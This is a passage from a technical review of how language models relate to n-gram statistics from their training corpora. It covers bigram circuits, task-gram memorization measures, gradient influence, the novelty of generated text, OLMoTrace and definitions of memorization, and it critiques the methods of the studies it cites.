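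The loss on both kinds of text fell until between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The first fall and rise fit the other studies, since the models approached the short n-gram tables and then moved away from them. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the text in its prompt. In copies of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia saved later in training, the loss fell over the course of each passage, as we would expect if the model were adapting to the nonsense.

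A passage of about 2,000 tokens is too short to teach a model most English 2-grams. The large models therefore probably retained much of this information from training and used it when the longer context was useless. The smallest models got worse again late in training, perhaps because they lacked the capacity to retain it.

### N-gram neurons and bigram circuits

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, also looked for n-gram statistics inside models, by recording which neurons (individual units of the network) became active as Meta's OPT models processed text. Some neurons became active almost only when one of a few particular tokens appeared, whatever came before it. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 of these. Larger models generally had more of them, and also had more neurons specialized for particular 2-grams and 3-grams.

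One neuron detected "weather" and made "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next token, much like a row in a 2-gram table. But it also responded to "Weather", which would have a separate row in an exact table. The evidence is also limited because Voita and colleagues observed when neurons were active but did not measure how much the model's predictions depended on them.

Chang and Bergen tested this dependence for 2-grams (bigrams). They kept the parameters that convert tokens into vectors and back, then looked for a small set of the other parameters that could reproduce 2-gram predictions with the rest set to zero. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, 0.17% of these other parameters were enough for a correlation of 0.96 with 2-gram predictions, compared with 0.63 for the whole model. Deleting only this small set made the model repeat one common token. Deleting the same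 number of random parameters from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

These bigram circuits lasted long after the full model's predictions had moved away from 2-grams. They reproduced the 2-gram table most efficiently around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model was closest to it. At the end of training, a circuit of 500,000 parameters still reached an estimated correlation of 0.92, down from 0.95.

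A search through a billion parameters could find such a set by luck, and Chang and Bergen did find weaker versions in untrained models. The deletion test is good evidence against luck, but it doesn't show that the circuit only predicts 2-grams. The circuit overlaps 15 times more than expected by chance with the parameters that matter most for the model's predictions in general, so deleting it may destroy other abilities too.

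The internal evidence supports the view that language models compute something like short n-gram statistics. But neither study found a comparable circuit for 5-grams, and we can't tell from the existence of a bigram circuit how much it contributes to any particular answer. The rest of the network can override it, and the correlation of 0.63 for the whole model suggests that this often happens.

### What the unexplained variance can contain

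A regression with an R² of 0.98 could still miss most of what makes a model useful. R² gives every word the same weight, but a few words can decide whether an answer is right. For 1,000 words with the same standard deviation of 4 bits as before, the total variation is 1,000 × 4² = 16,000, and 2% of this is 320. The regression could be exactly right on 980 words and off by 4 bits on each of the other 20, since 20 × 4² = 320. An error of 4 bits is a factor of 16, such as the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 80% and giving it 5%. If those 20 words were the answers to 20 hard questions, the regression would be off by a factor of 16 on every answer.

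The timing of models' progress on tests supports the same conclusion. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen found that models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) mostly rose after the models had learned 5-grams, when the three statistics explained less of their behaviour.

In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) studied how well language models' probabilities predict how long people's eyes stay on each word. The models closest to n-gram statistics predicted these times best. More advanced models can be better at predicting text but worse at predicting reading times, which Michaelov and Levy attribute to the more complex statistics these models learn.

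*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with an ∞-gram model, which isn't limited to five words. On questions from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the rank correlation between the Pythia and ∞-gram probabilities rose during training, peaked, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came after the peak, so a closer match with n-gram statistics can't explain it. But on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy improved both before and after the peak.

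The Pile probably contains many of the facts needed to answer TriviaQA questions, in other wordings, so the late improvement on TriviaQA doesn't show that the models worked out answers that were missing from their training text.

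## Comparing task answers with what the corpus says

One TriviaQA question asks which female artist had hits with "Feel Like Making Love" and "The First Time Ever I Saw Your Face". A model could learn the answer, Roberta Flack, from music articles in its training text, but an n-gram table of the same articles would hardly help. The ∞-gram model looks up the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus, which here might be "for which female artist?". Those words fit a question about any female singer, and the song titles come too early in the prompt to affect the estimate.

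Most matches on TriviaQA are short. Li and colleagues found that the ∞-gram model matched at most four tokens in 72% of cases and more than eight in only 1%.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, instead counted documents that contain both a phrase from the question and a phrase from the answer, however far apart. This count would include an article that names the song in its first paragraph and Flack in its third.

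The same idea works for translation. In slides for a talk of the same title, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025) use the German sentence "Morgen fliege ich nach Kanada zur Konferenz". A search for the whole sentence together with its English translation finds nothing, but many documents may contain both "Morgen" and "Tomorrow", or other matching pieces of the two sentences.

### The task-gram table

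To build the list of phrase pairs, which Wang and colleagues call a task-gram table, a program starts with example questions and answers. It lists every n-gram in each question and every n-gram in its answer, and forms all possible pairs. A separate neural network turns each phrase into a vector, and the program keeps the pairs whose vectors point in similar directions:

table = all pairs (q, a) with q from a question, a from its answer, q ≠ a, and cosine(q, a) > γ

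The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. On the question-answering tasks, the threshold γ was 0.75 for 3-grams and 0.65 for 5-grams. The program then searches the corpus and drops any pair whose n-grams never occur in the same document.

For translation, the surviving pairs are mostly phrases and their translations, such as "stabilization of the financial" and "estabilización del sector financiero". TriviaQA answers are short, so the second phrase is always the whole answer. For the Flack question, "roberta flack" is paired with "feel like making", but also with "first time ever", which is a much weaker clue.

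On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the table also pairs question phrases with wrong options. One question asks what to check before giving a baby a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. The right answer is previous seizures, but the table also pairs "tetanus pertussis dtap" with "allergy to eggs".

The corpus estimate is again a division:

P(a | q) = count(q and a in the same document) / count(q)

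Unlike the n-gram estimates in earlier sections, these don't have to add up to 1, because one document can mention several possible answers. They also don't account for what the document says about the two phrases, so an article stating that Roberta Flack did not record a song counts the same as one stating that she did.

### From counts to a correlation

The model's side of the comparison is the probability it gives to the correct answer after reading the instruction and the whole question. For an answer of several tokens, the probabilities of the tokens are multiplied together. Here is the calculation for the Flack question and one about tapioca, with invented numbers:

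| Question phrase | Answer | Count of phrase | Count with answer | Corpus estimate | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feel like making | roberta flack | 1,000 | 40 | 0.040 | 0.50 |
| fleshy root contains | tapioca | 40 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| first time ever | roberta flack | 50,000 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| grows several feet | tapioca | 2,000 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.20 |

Distributional memorization is the Spearman rank correlation between the last two columns, calculated over all the pairs in a test set:

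Mem = ρ(log P_corpus, log P_model)

Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranks. The corpus estimates have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model's probabilities are tied within each question, so they have ranks 1.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.45.

That seems low for a model that agrees with the corpus about which answer is better supported. Flack has the higher estimate among the two specific phrases and also among the two generic ones. The correlation is low because "first time ever" is a common phrase and "fleshy root contains" is a rare one, a difference unrelated to the model. A modest correlation on TriviaQA could therefore understate how closely a model follows its corpus. Because of the ties, pairs from the same question are also not independent, so a significance test that assumes independence will overstate the evidence.

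Wang and colleagues chose rank correlation because it takes less computation than comparing whole distributions, which would require a probability for every phrase that could be the answer.

### Results on four tasks

Wang and colleagues tested Pythia models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters against the Pile, and ran part of the analysis on OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using Dolma. Besides TriviaQA, they used MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from law to elementary mathematics; WMT-09, a set of sentences to translate between European languages; and GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school mathematics problems. They checked that the Pile shared no 8-grams with the test sets.

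Wang and colleagues first compared performance with the number of matching phrase pairs in the corpus. In all four tasks, models with more than 410 million parameters did better on examples with more matching pairs, and the effect was generally stronger in larger models. This suggests memorization, but they point out that more relevant text could also help a model learn a general skill. They intended the correlation to distinguish between these explanations.

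| Task | Correlation with task-gram estimates | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Significant: above 0.35 with 3-grams, below 0.25 with 5-grams | Rose |
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | Above 0.25 with 3-grams | Fell |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | Weaker with 3-grams, similar with 5-grams | Fell |
| WMT-09 translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs absent from the corpus |
| GSM8K | Not significant | More disagreement in ranking |

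(The paper also attributes the TriviaQA figure above 0.35 to 5-grams in one sentence. That contradicts its own comparison of 3-grams and 5-grams and is probably a slip.)

TriviaQA was the only task on which larger models both performed better and matched the pair counts more closely. Wang and colleagues conclude that factual recall improves through memorization. Even so, 0.35 is a modest correlation. The corpus ranks account for about 12% (0.35²) of the variance in the model's ranks.

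On MMLU, the correlation fell as models grew, even in the knowledge subjects. Wang and colleagues suggest that these questions concern rarer facts, so a model has to depart from the corpus frequencies to answer them. The split between knowledge and reasoning is debatable, because it puts clinical knowledge and logical fallacies under knowledge but college medicine and high-school biology under reasoning.

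For translation, where no correlation was significant, the researchers counted the phrase pairs a model produced that appear in no training document. Larger models produced more of these pairs, which the researchers interpret as better generalization. But a new pair can also be a mistranslation. In one of the paper's examples, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia translated "golden parachutes" (large payments to departing executives) as "bonos de la parrilla", roughly "grill bonuses".

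For GSM8K, Wang and colleagues switched to the Kendall distance, the share of item pairs that appear in opposite orders in two rankings, and found that it rose with model size. This distance is a rank correlation on a different scale, where 0 means the same order and 0.5 means no relationship, so switching to it can't turn an insignificant correlation into good evidence of generalization.

### Why the ∞-gram model did worse

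On TriviaQA and MMLU, the ∞-gram model never correlated more strongly with the language models than the task-gram estimates did, and its correlation fell as the language models got larger. We would expect the task-gram table to do better because it can connect a song title with a singer.

The way the paper handles zeros may also have put the ∞-gram model at a disadvantage. If the model gives a token in the answer a probability of zero, the calculation ignores that token, which amounts to giving it a probability of 1. For example, if the model gives "Roberta" 0 and "Flack" 0.9, the answer scores 0.9. If it gave "Roberta" 0.01 instead, the answer would score only 0.009, despite having more support. Errors like this distort the ranking and could lower the correlation by an unknown amount.

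The choice of table also changes the conclusion on TriviaQA. Larger models matched the task-gram estimates more closely but the ∞-gram estimates less closely. A researcher who saw only the ∞-gram results would conclude that larger models memorize less on this task, which Wang and colleagues consider the clearest case of memorization.

### Estimating the influence of documents

Retraining a model without particular documents could show that they caused its answer, which a correlation can't. Retraining a large model takes too much compute, so Wang and colleagues estimated the effect from gradients. A gradient contains one number per parameter, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on the current document. If a test question has a similar gradient, the same step lowers the loss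 on the question too.

The estimate multiplies the two gradients number by number, adds up the results, and repeats this for several saved copies of the model:

influence = Σ over saved copies (document gradient · question gradient)

In a model with two parameters, the dot product of a document's gradient (2, 1) and a question's gradient (1, 3) is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, so training on the document helps with the question. If the question's gradient were (1, −3), the dot product would be −1, and training on the document would hurt slightly.

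For each test example, the researchers sampled 50 documents that contained both phrases of a pair and 50 that contained only the answer phrase. Documents with both phrases had more influence on TriviaQA, MMLU and WMT-09 at every model size. The difference was smallest on WMT-09, the translation task. As models grew, influence rose slightly on TriviaQA and fell on MMLU and WMT-09.

The comparison between the two kinds of document is the most useful because it uses the same questions and models. It supports the idea that the table finds relevant text. Comparisons between tasks or model sizes are less reliable because the result depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction. A question that the model already answers confidently has a small gradient, so any document will seem to have little influence on it.

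Influence also does not distinguish memorization from generalization. An article about Roberta Flack could help a model answer the question because the model stored a sentence from it or learned the fact in a form it can use with any wording.

### Rewriting the instruction

If factual questions depend on memorization, an instruction that resembles the training text might help with them, while an unfamiliar one might help with reasoning. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the instruction over several rounds. After each round, GPT-4o received the average corpus count of the n-grams in its latest version, and tried either to raise it or to lower it. The table shows the accuracy with each kind of instruction:

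| Model | GSM8K, familiar | GSM8K, unfamiliar | TriviaQA, familiar | TriviaQA, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.6% | 2.8% | 17% | 9% |
| Pythia 12B | 2.7% | 2.8% | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia-Instruct 6.9B | 6.3% | 7.3% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 2.5% | 3.1% | 36.4% | 29.8% |
| OLMo-Instruct 7B | 6.3% | 7.9% | 29% | 10% |

All ten comparisons went in the predicted direction, but the differences on GSM8K are tiny. Out of about 1,000 test problems, the gap for Pythia 12B is one problem, and the largest gap for any model is about 16.

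On TriviaQA, four of the five differences are too large to be chance; the exception is Pythia-Instruct, with a gap of 0.3 points. But these differences may have little to do with memorization. For OLMo, the familiar instruction asked for "a single word or concise phrase" and the unfamiliar one for "a clear and specific word or brief phrase". These mean almost the same thing, yet OLMo-Instruct's accuracy fell from 29% with the familiar instruction to 10% with the unfamiliar one. TriviaQA was scored by exact match, so a model that replies with a full sentence can get no credit for a correct answer. The unfamiliar instruction may have produced more replies in the wrong format.

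Testing many instructions of each kind and scoring the answers less strictly would show whether familiarity matters. The paper reports only accuracy for these instructions. Measuring the correlation again under each one would show whether a familiar instruction makes the model follow the corpus more closely.

### What a low correlation can mean

Wang and colleagues define distributional generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so a model generalizes more when its probabilities agree less with the corpus estimates. This definition doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. The correlation with the corpus estimates would be near zero both for a model that gave every answer a random probability and for a model that worked out every answer correctly regardless of how often the answer appears in the corpus, so the two would count as generalizing equally.

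This matters most for GSM8K. Wang and colleagues write that their results there confirm that generalization drives improvement, but the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. Because accuracy was too low to show a trend, the researchers instead measured how similar the models' written steps were to the reference solutions. A model that can't solve the problems would also show no correlation with the corpus.

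A high correlation is also ambiguous because, as with the n-gram correlations in the previous section, any good learner will agree with the counts to some extent.

Wang and colleagues reply in the slides that larger models scored higher on MMLU while their correlation with the corpus fell. If the correlation had fallen because the larger models were answering more randomly, their scores should have fallen too. This argument is reasonable for MMLU, and a similar one works for translation, which also improved with model size. It is weak for GSM8K, where the models performed very poorly.

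Even on MMLU, the argument rests on comparing two averages, and the questions that lowered the correlation may not be the ones that larger models learned to answer. The earlier results on pair counts make this a concern, because the advantage on examples with more related text tended to grow with model size. A better test would use questions of similar difficulty that have few or no matching pairs in the corpus. If larger models improved on those, memorized pairs could not explain the improvement.

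### The cost of building the table

In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) object that building task-grams for the corpora behind modern commercial models "remains largely infeasible". They propose a measure of memorization that doesn't require searching the whole corpus.

A 25-word sentence has 23 3-grams, so a sentence and a translation of the same length give 23 × 23 = 529 candidate pairs. The translation table came from about 20 million sentence pairs of European Parliament proceedings. If every sentence had 25 words, there would be more than 10 billion candidate pairs before any filtering.

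Infini-gram only approximates the number of documents that contain both phrases in a pair, and it sometimes misses rare pairs. Wang and colleagues therefore used a different search system, WIMBD, for pairs and used infini-gram only for single phrases. One limitation they list is that WIMBD has difficulty with corpora as large as Dolma.

Pairs have been counted in Dolma for GSM8K, so the method is possible at 3 trillion tokens for a small test. A developer could also build a table for one task at a time rather than one for everything a model can do. The larger obstacle for outside researchers is that they can't search a private corpus.

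### The correlation during pretraining, and what came after

Li and colleagues used the ∞-gram version of distributional memorization to study when Pythia models learn short phrases. The correlation on TriviaQA, described in the previous section, peaked before most of the improvement in accuracy. The researchers compared this timing with changes in the models' internal vectors.

For each saved copy of a model, they ran about 15,000 web texts through it and collected the vector at the last token of each. They then measured how many directions these vectors vary in. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variance along each direction, the effective rank is

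effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four directions with 25% of the variance each give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.2.

The effective rank collapsed at the very start of training, when the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold and later shrank again. The ∞-gram correlation rose as the effective rank grew, and peaked near the end of that growth. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA came later, as the rank shrank. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift from learning short phrases to using longer contexts.

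A simplified mathematical model reproduced the same sequence when some tokens were much more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens to distinguish. Common tokens separated first, and rarer ones then had to share the directions already in use. This suggests a possible cause, but the researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational.

The two studies draw nearly opposite conclusions from TriviaQA. Li and colleagues take the late rise in accuracy as evidence that models go beyond memorized phrases, while Wang and colleagues consider TriviaQA the task that depends most on memorization. Both results could be right, because the ∞-gram model mostly uses the last few tokens of a question, while the task-gram table can use the song titles. A model that learned late in training to connect those titles with Roberta Flack would agree less with the ∞-gram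 model and more with the task-gram table. Tracking the task-gram correlation through training would test this, but neither study did so.

Li and colleagues also tracked the effective rank through post-training, the further training that turns a model into an assistant, but did not measure the ∞-gram correlation during this stage. They used Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter assistant built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The effective rank grew while the model trained on example answers, and again while it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. It shrank during reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

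The model's behaviour also changed. After reinforcement learning, it solved more competition mathematics problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. Li and colleagues suggest that it had become better at producing its preferred solutions and worse at exploring others. They also suggest that the growth during training on example answers reflects memorization of those examples.

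The resemblance to pretraining, where rank grew as the match with n-grams became closer, is not enough to establish that. A direct test would need an n-gram table that includes the post-training examples.

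## Matching generated text against the corpus

Most of the comparisons so far used a model's predictions for human-written text. Researchers can also have a model generate text and check how much of it already appears in the corpus.

The usual score is the share of n-grams in the text that the corpus doesn't contain:

novelty at n = (n-grams in the text that are missing from the corpus) / (all n-grams in the text)

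Suppose a model trained on the five-sentence corpus writes "the dog sat on the rug ." The sentence is new, but the corpus contains both "the dog sat on the" and "sat on the rug .", so the model could have joined two copied pieces. The score depends on n:

| n | n-grams in the sentence | Missing from the corpus | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 7, 6, 5 and 4 | none | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 ("dog sat on the rug") | 33% |
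| 6 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A corpus of a trillion tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 is large enough to contain every possible 2-gram 400 times, but only a tiny fraction of the possible 7-grams.

Longer n-grams are also more likely to cross from one copied piece to the next. If a text consisted entirely of copied runs of 20 tokens, and every n-gram that crossed a join were new, 20% of its n-grams would be new at n = 5, 45% at n = 10 and 100% at n = 21.

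In the held-out Pile documents, which represent human writing, the effective n was at least 5 for more than 90% of tokens, so fewer than 10% of the 4-grams were novel. The median effective n was 7, so at least half of the 7-grams were novel. A model whose 7-grams are 50% novel may therefore be copying no more than a person does, and a novelty score is hard to interpret without a human score at the same n.

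### ∞-gram perplexity and its zeros

Another score, the perplexity of the text under the ∞-gram model, does not require choosing n. Higher values mean the text is less like the corpus. In the toy sentence, the first five tokens have probabilities 9/33, 2/9, 1/2, 1 and 1. The context "the dog sat on the" occurs once in the corpus, before "mat", so "rug" has probability zero and the perplexity is infinite.

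An infinite perplexity is not much use as a score, and the result depends on how a researcher avoids it. Wang and colleagues ignored tokens with zero probability when they scored task answers. Doing that here would give a perplexity of 1.65, the same as for "the dog sat on the mat .", which is a copy of a corpus sentence. Ignoring the zero removes the only evidence that the sentence is new. If we instead shorten the context until we reach one that "rug" follows in the corpus, we get "sat on the", which gives "rug" a probability of 1/3 and the sentence a perplexity of 1.93.

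### What happens when models write

Liu and colleagues gave several models the first 50 tokens of documents from the Pile's validation set and had them generate the rest. They measured the effective n at each token and how often the ∞-gram model agreed with the generated text.

The experiments used three ways of choosing each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Temperature sampling draws a token at random after making the model's probabilities either more even or more uneven. Nucleus sampling draws at random from only the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them to make up a fixed share of the total probability, such as 90%.

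With the largest Llama-2, more randomness led to a lower effective n and less agreement with the ∞-gram model. The spread of effective n was closest to that of human text with nucleus sampling. Greedy decoding had a higher effective n than human text, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that it could cause too much memorization and too little variety. But greedy decoding also avoids unlikely words, and a sentence made of common phrases will have long matches in a large corpus even if the model memorized no particular document.

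Under greedy decoding, larger models had a slightly higher effective n and agreed more with the ∞-gram model. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models memorize more and are more likely to copy. GPT-Neo and GPT-J agreed with the ∞-gram model more than Llama-2 did, probably because they were trained on the Pile. Overall, agreement was about as high for machine-written text as for human text.

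With the two random methods, agreement rose almost steadily as the effective n increased, but with greedy decoding it fluctuated, more rapidly in the smaller models. For the smallest Llama-2 model, it fell sharply at effective n values of 20, 24, 28 and 32. These fluctuations remain unexplained. Liu and colleagues suspect that the way transformers encode each token's position causes them, but did not test this.

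The reported chance of such drops arising by accident is below 10^−99, but that calculation treats every token as independent evidence. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, so a few documents could supply thousands of nearly identical data points. Removing repeated passages and measuring again would be a simple check.

### Do larger models write less novel text?

Liu and colleagues found that larger models stay closer to the corpus. According to Wang and colleagues, Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) also found that larger models produce fewer novel n-grams. But in Wang and colleagues' own translation experiment, larger models produced more phrase pairs that don't appear together in any training document.

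Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompts explain the difference. Merrill and colleagues used prompts from the Pile's validation set, which resembles the training text and may make a model more likely to rely on memorized text. The translation prompts were unlike most of the Pile, so the models had to generalize. The infini-gram experiment fits this explanation, since it also used validation-set prompts.

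But the two studies also counted different things. A phrase and its translation can form a new pair even when both are common. Wang and colleagues report the number of new pairs, not their share of all pairs. A model that translates badly has fewer chances to produce a new pair, because few of its phrases correspond to the source. In one of their examples, a sentence about a vote in the US House of Representatives, the 410-million-parameter Pythia added a proposal from a "Regional Development Commission for Social Security". The 12-billion-parameter model's translation had eight matching 4-gram pairs, such as "reaction of the market" and "La reacción del mercado".

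The number of new pairs could therefore rise with model size simply because larger models translate more of the sentence. Applying both measures to both kinds of prompt would show whether the kind of prompt affects the results.

### Novelty of meaning

A paraphrase can share no long n-gram with its source and still say nothing new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compared texts by meaning. They define the novelty of an output as its distance from the closest passage in the corpus:

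novelty = smallest value of (1 − cosine(output vector, passage vector)) over all passages

Their program first retrieves the 100 passages most similar to the output. A slower, more precise program then compares pieces of the output, 50 to 500 tokens long, with these passages. The researchers divide each score by the median score of human-written text of the same length that is not in the corpus. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as the human text is, and a higher result means it is less novel.

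The tests used SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Converting the training text to vectors took about 8,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, but the vectors can be reused.

In one experiment, the models wrote either with no prompt passage or by continuing a 1,000-token passage from Reddit or a scientific paper. With a passage, SmolLM scored about 1, and SmolLM2 was slightly less novel. Both models were closer to the corpus without a passage, especially in short pieces. Davydov and colleagues expected this, because a model with no context produces text typical of its training data.

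Topic may explain part of the difference. A model that continues a Reddit thread stays near the topics of the human texts used for scaling, while a model with no prompt can generate text on the topics most common in its training data. That text would have closer matches in the corpus even if the model copied no more than it does when continuing a thread.

The second experiment used benchmark questions and kept only correct answers, because nonsense is also far from everything in the corpus. The larger SmolLM2 models gave less novel answers than the smaller ones. This agrees with Merrill and colleagues, even though the prompts were test questions rather than corpus-like passages for the models to continue. The choice of prompts therefore may not fully explain why studies disagree about the effect of scale.

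The evidence for this effect of size is not strong. On GSM8K, the smaller base model answered 40 questions correctly and the larger one 394, and those 40 were probably easier questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the order of the instruction-tuned models reversed when the researchers scaled the scores with a different set of human answers. Dividing both scores by the same number could not change their order, so each model must have had its own baseline, probably taken from the questions it answered correctly.

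Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on example requests and answers, generally made the outputs more novel. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the larger SmolLM2 base model answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88, while the instruction-tuned version warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. The benchmark's answer is that the gum passes through, so the correctness filter seems to have been lenient.

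Comparing a tuned model only with its pretraining corpus can't distinguish a new idea from a sentence the model learned in a later stage of training. When asked how many people are in its family, the tuned model replied that as an AI it has no personal experiences. That answer scored 0.52, which counts as highly novel, but Davydov and colleagues point out that tuning explicitly teaches such behaviour.

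### Novel phrases and good writing

Some researchers use n-gram novelty as a measure of creativity. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 26 professional writers. The writers read 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 passages that OLMo models had written from one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* passages. They judged whether each highlighted expression made sense by itself, made sense in context, and was original. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions.

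To choose which expressions to highlight, the researchers found the smallest n at which at least one of an expression's n-grams was missing from the corpus, then calculated the share missing at that n. For "the dog sat on the rug ." this is 33% at n = 5. About half of the expressions had a share above 15% and qualified.

The main analysis used ∞-gram perplexity. The paper's formula gives infinity whenever a token has zero probability, and the paper does not explain how such cases were handled. A one-standard-deviation increase in log perplexity roughly doubled the odds that a writer would find an expression creative. But among the quarter of expressions with the highest perplexity, writers still judged the expression not creative about 91% of the time.

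The 91% figure is weaker evidence against n-gram novelty than it seems. The writers rated only 7% of the highlighted expressions as original, so any measure would mostly pick out expressions they did not find creative. Better evidence is that a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses very common words to describe an emotionally distant partner.

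More unusual expressions, as measured by perplexity, also fitted their context less well in the OLMo passages, whereas perplexity had no effect on fit in the human passages. Only the larger and newer model, OLMo-2, differed clearly from the human writers. A small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found differences in the same direction, but they were not significant. In that follow-up, a writer marked GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is highly novel by n-grams, as not making sense in context.

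When novelty is used to evaluate a model's abilities, a high score can therefore come from mistakes. Davydov and colleagues sensibly guard against this by keeping only correct answers, but that method doesn't work for fiction, which has no correct answers.

### OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI described by Liu, shows users which phrases in a model's answer also appear in the model's training data, and in which documents, whereas novelty scores summarize a whole text. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training examples, which most n-gram tables leave out.

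The program finds every phrase in the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. Phrases can't begin or end in the middle of a word or continue past the end of a sentence. To select the rarest phrases, the program multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each one and keeps those with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in Liu's tests, it would keep 23 phrases.

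OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping phrases and uses BM25 to rank the documents by the words they share with the user's question and the answer.

The whole search takes about 4.5 seconds, partly because a suffix array needs only one lookup to find the longest match from any starting point. Suppose the corpus is "aabaca" and the answer continues "abba" from the starting point. The corpus doesn't contain "abba", but in alphabetical order it would fall between the suffixes "abaca" and "aca". It shares "ab" with the first and only "a" with the second, so the longest match is "ab". No other suffix can match further, because alphabetical order places the suffixes that share the most opening letters with "abba" next to where it would go.

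In 98 conversations, the phrases OLMoTrace kept had an average length of 10.4 tokens. About 97% of the retrieved documents came from pretraining data. Another 2.4% came from post-training data, which is about 70 times its share of the training text. The documents were often only loosely relevant. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o gave the top-ranked document an average of 1.82, where a score of about 2 means the document is on the same topic as the answer.

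### Why a match does not prove the source

In one of Liu's examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found the same words in OLMo's training data. Many web pages contain this fact, and the model could have learned it from any of them, including pages that word it differently. The document shown is one of at most ten that OLMoTrace retrieved.

In another example, OLMo solved a competition problem by calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10. The same line of working, ending in 210, appears in a post-training dataset. OLMo may have copied it, but a model that had learned the formula would write the same line, because standard notation leaves few alternatives. In a third example, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story matched fan fiction about hobbits, which may itself have taken the phrase from elsewhere.

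Human writing would also produce matches. In Liu and colleagues' test of human-written text, the average match was about 8 tokens long, in a corpus less than a tenth the size of OLMoTrace's. That average isn't directly comparable to OLMoTrace's 10.4, because it covers every position in the text, while OLMoTrace's covers only the phrases the tool selected. Still, OLMoTrace would probably highlight many phrases in an article written yesterday by someone who has never seen the training data. Running it on new human writing would show how many highlights to expect when nobody has copied anything.

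Liu uses the heuristic that documents with the same wording as a model's answer are likely to have influenced it. Davydov and colleagues similarly describe n-gram search in general as a trade-off, in which researchers can cover the whole corpus but give up claims about cause. That trade-off may suit a user who wants to check a fact, since a document can confirm or contradict an answer whether or not the model learned from it.

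## When a corpus match and memorization come apart

When a phrase appears in both a model's answer and its training corpus, the model may have memorized it, or may be one that would have written it even without seeing it in training. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a definition of memorization that doesn't rest on the match alone, and two such definitions are common.

A model has extractably memorized a training passage if it produces the rest of the passage when given the start. In a typical test, the prompt is the first 50 tokens and the model has to reproduce the next 50 exactly.

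Counterfactual memorization is the drop in performance when the passage is left out of training. Tiwari and colleagues restate the definition from a 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

The averages cover many training runs on different random parts of the corpus, so this measure is far more expensive.

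The two definitions can disagree. Here is what we would expect for four kinds of text:

| Text | Does the model complete it? | Drop after removing one copy | Drop after removing every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number on a single web page | Only if memorized | Large | Large |
| Famous speech | Yes | Almost none | Large |
| Counting sequence | Yes | Almost none | Small |
| Common idiom | Yes | Almost none | Large |

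If a model completes the phone number, the number is memorized under both definitions, because a model is very unlikely to guess seven digits. A counting sequence also meets the extractable definition, but a model that has learned to count can continue it without having seen that passage.

Whether the speech and the idiom count as memorized depends on what the researchers remove from the training data. If the data contains a thousand copies of a speech, removing one barely affects the model's ability to recite it, so the model's counterfactual memorization of that copy is close to zero. The same is true of one sentence containing "have your cake and eat it too". If the researchers removed every copy of the speech and the idiom, the model probably couldn't reproduce either, because neither follows from the rules of English.

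### Text that a model can predict without having seen it

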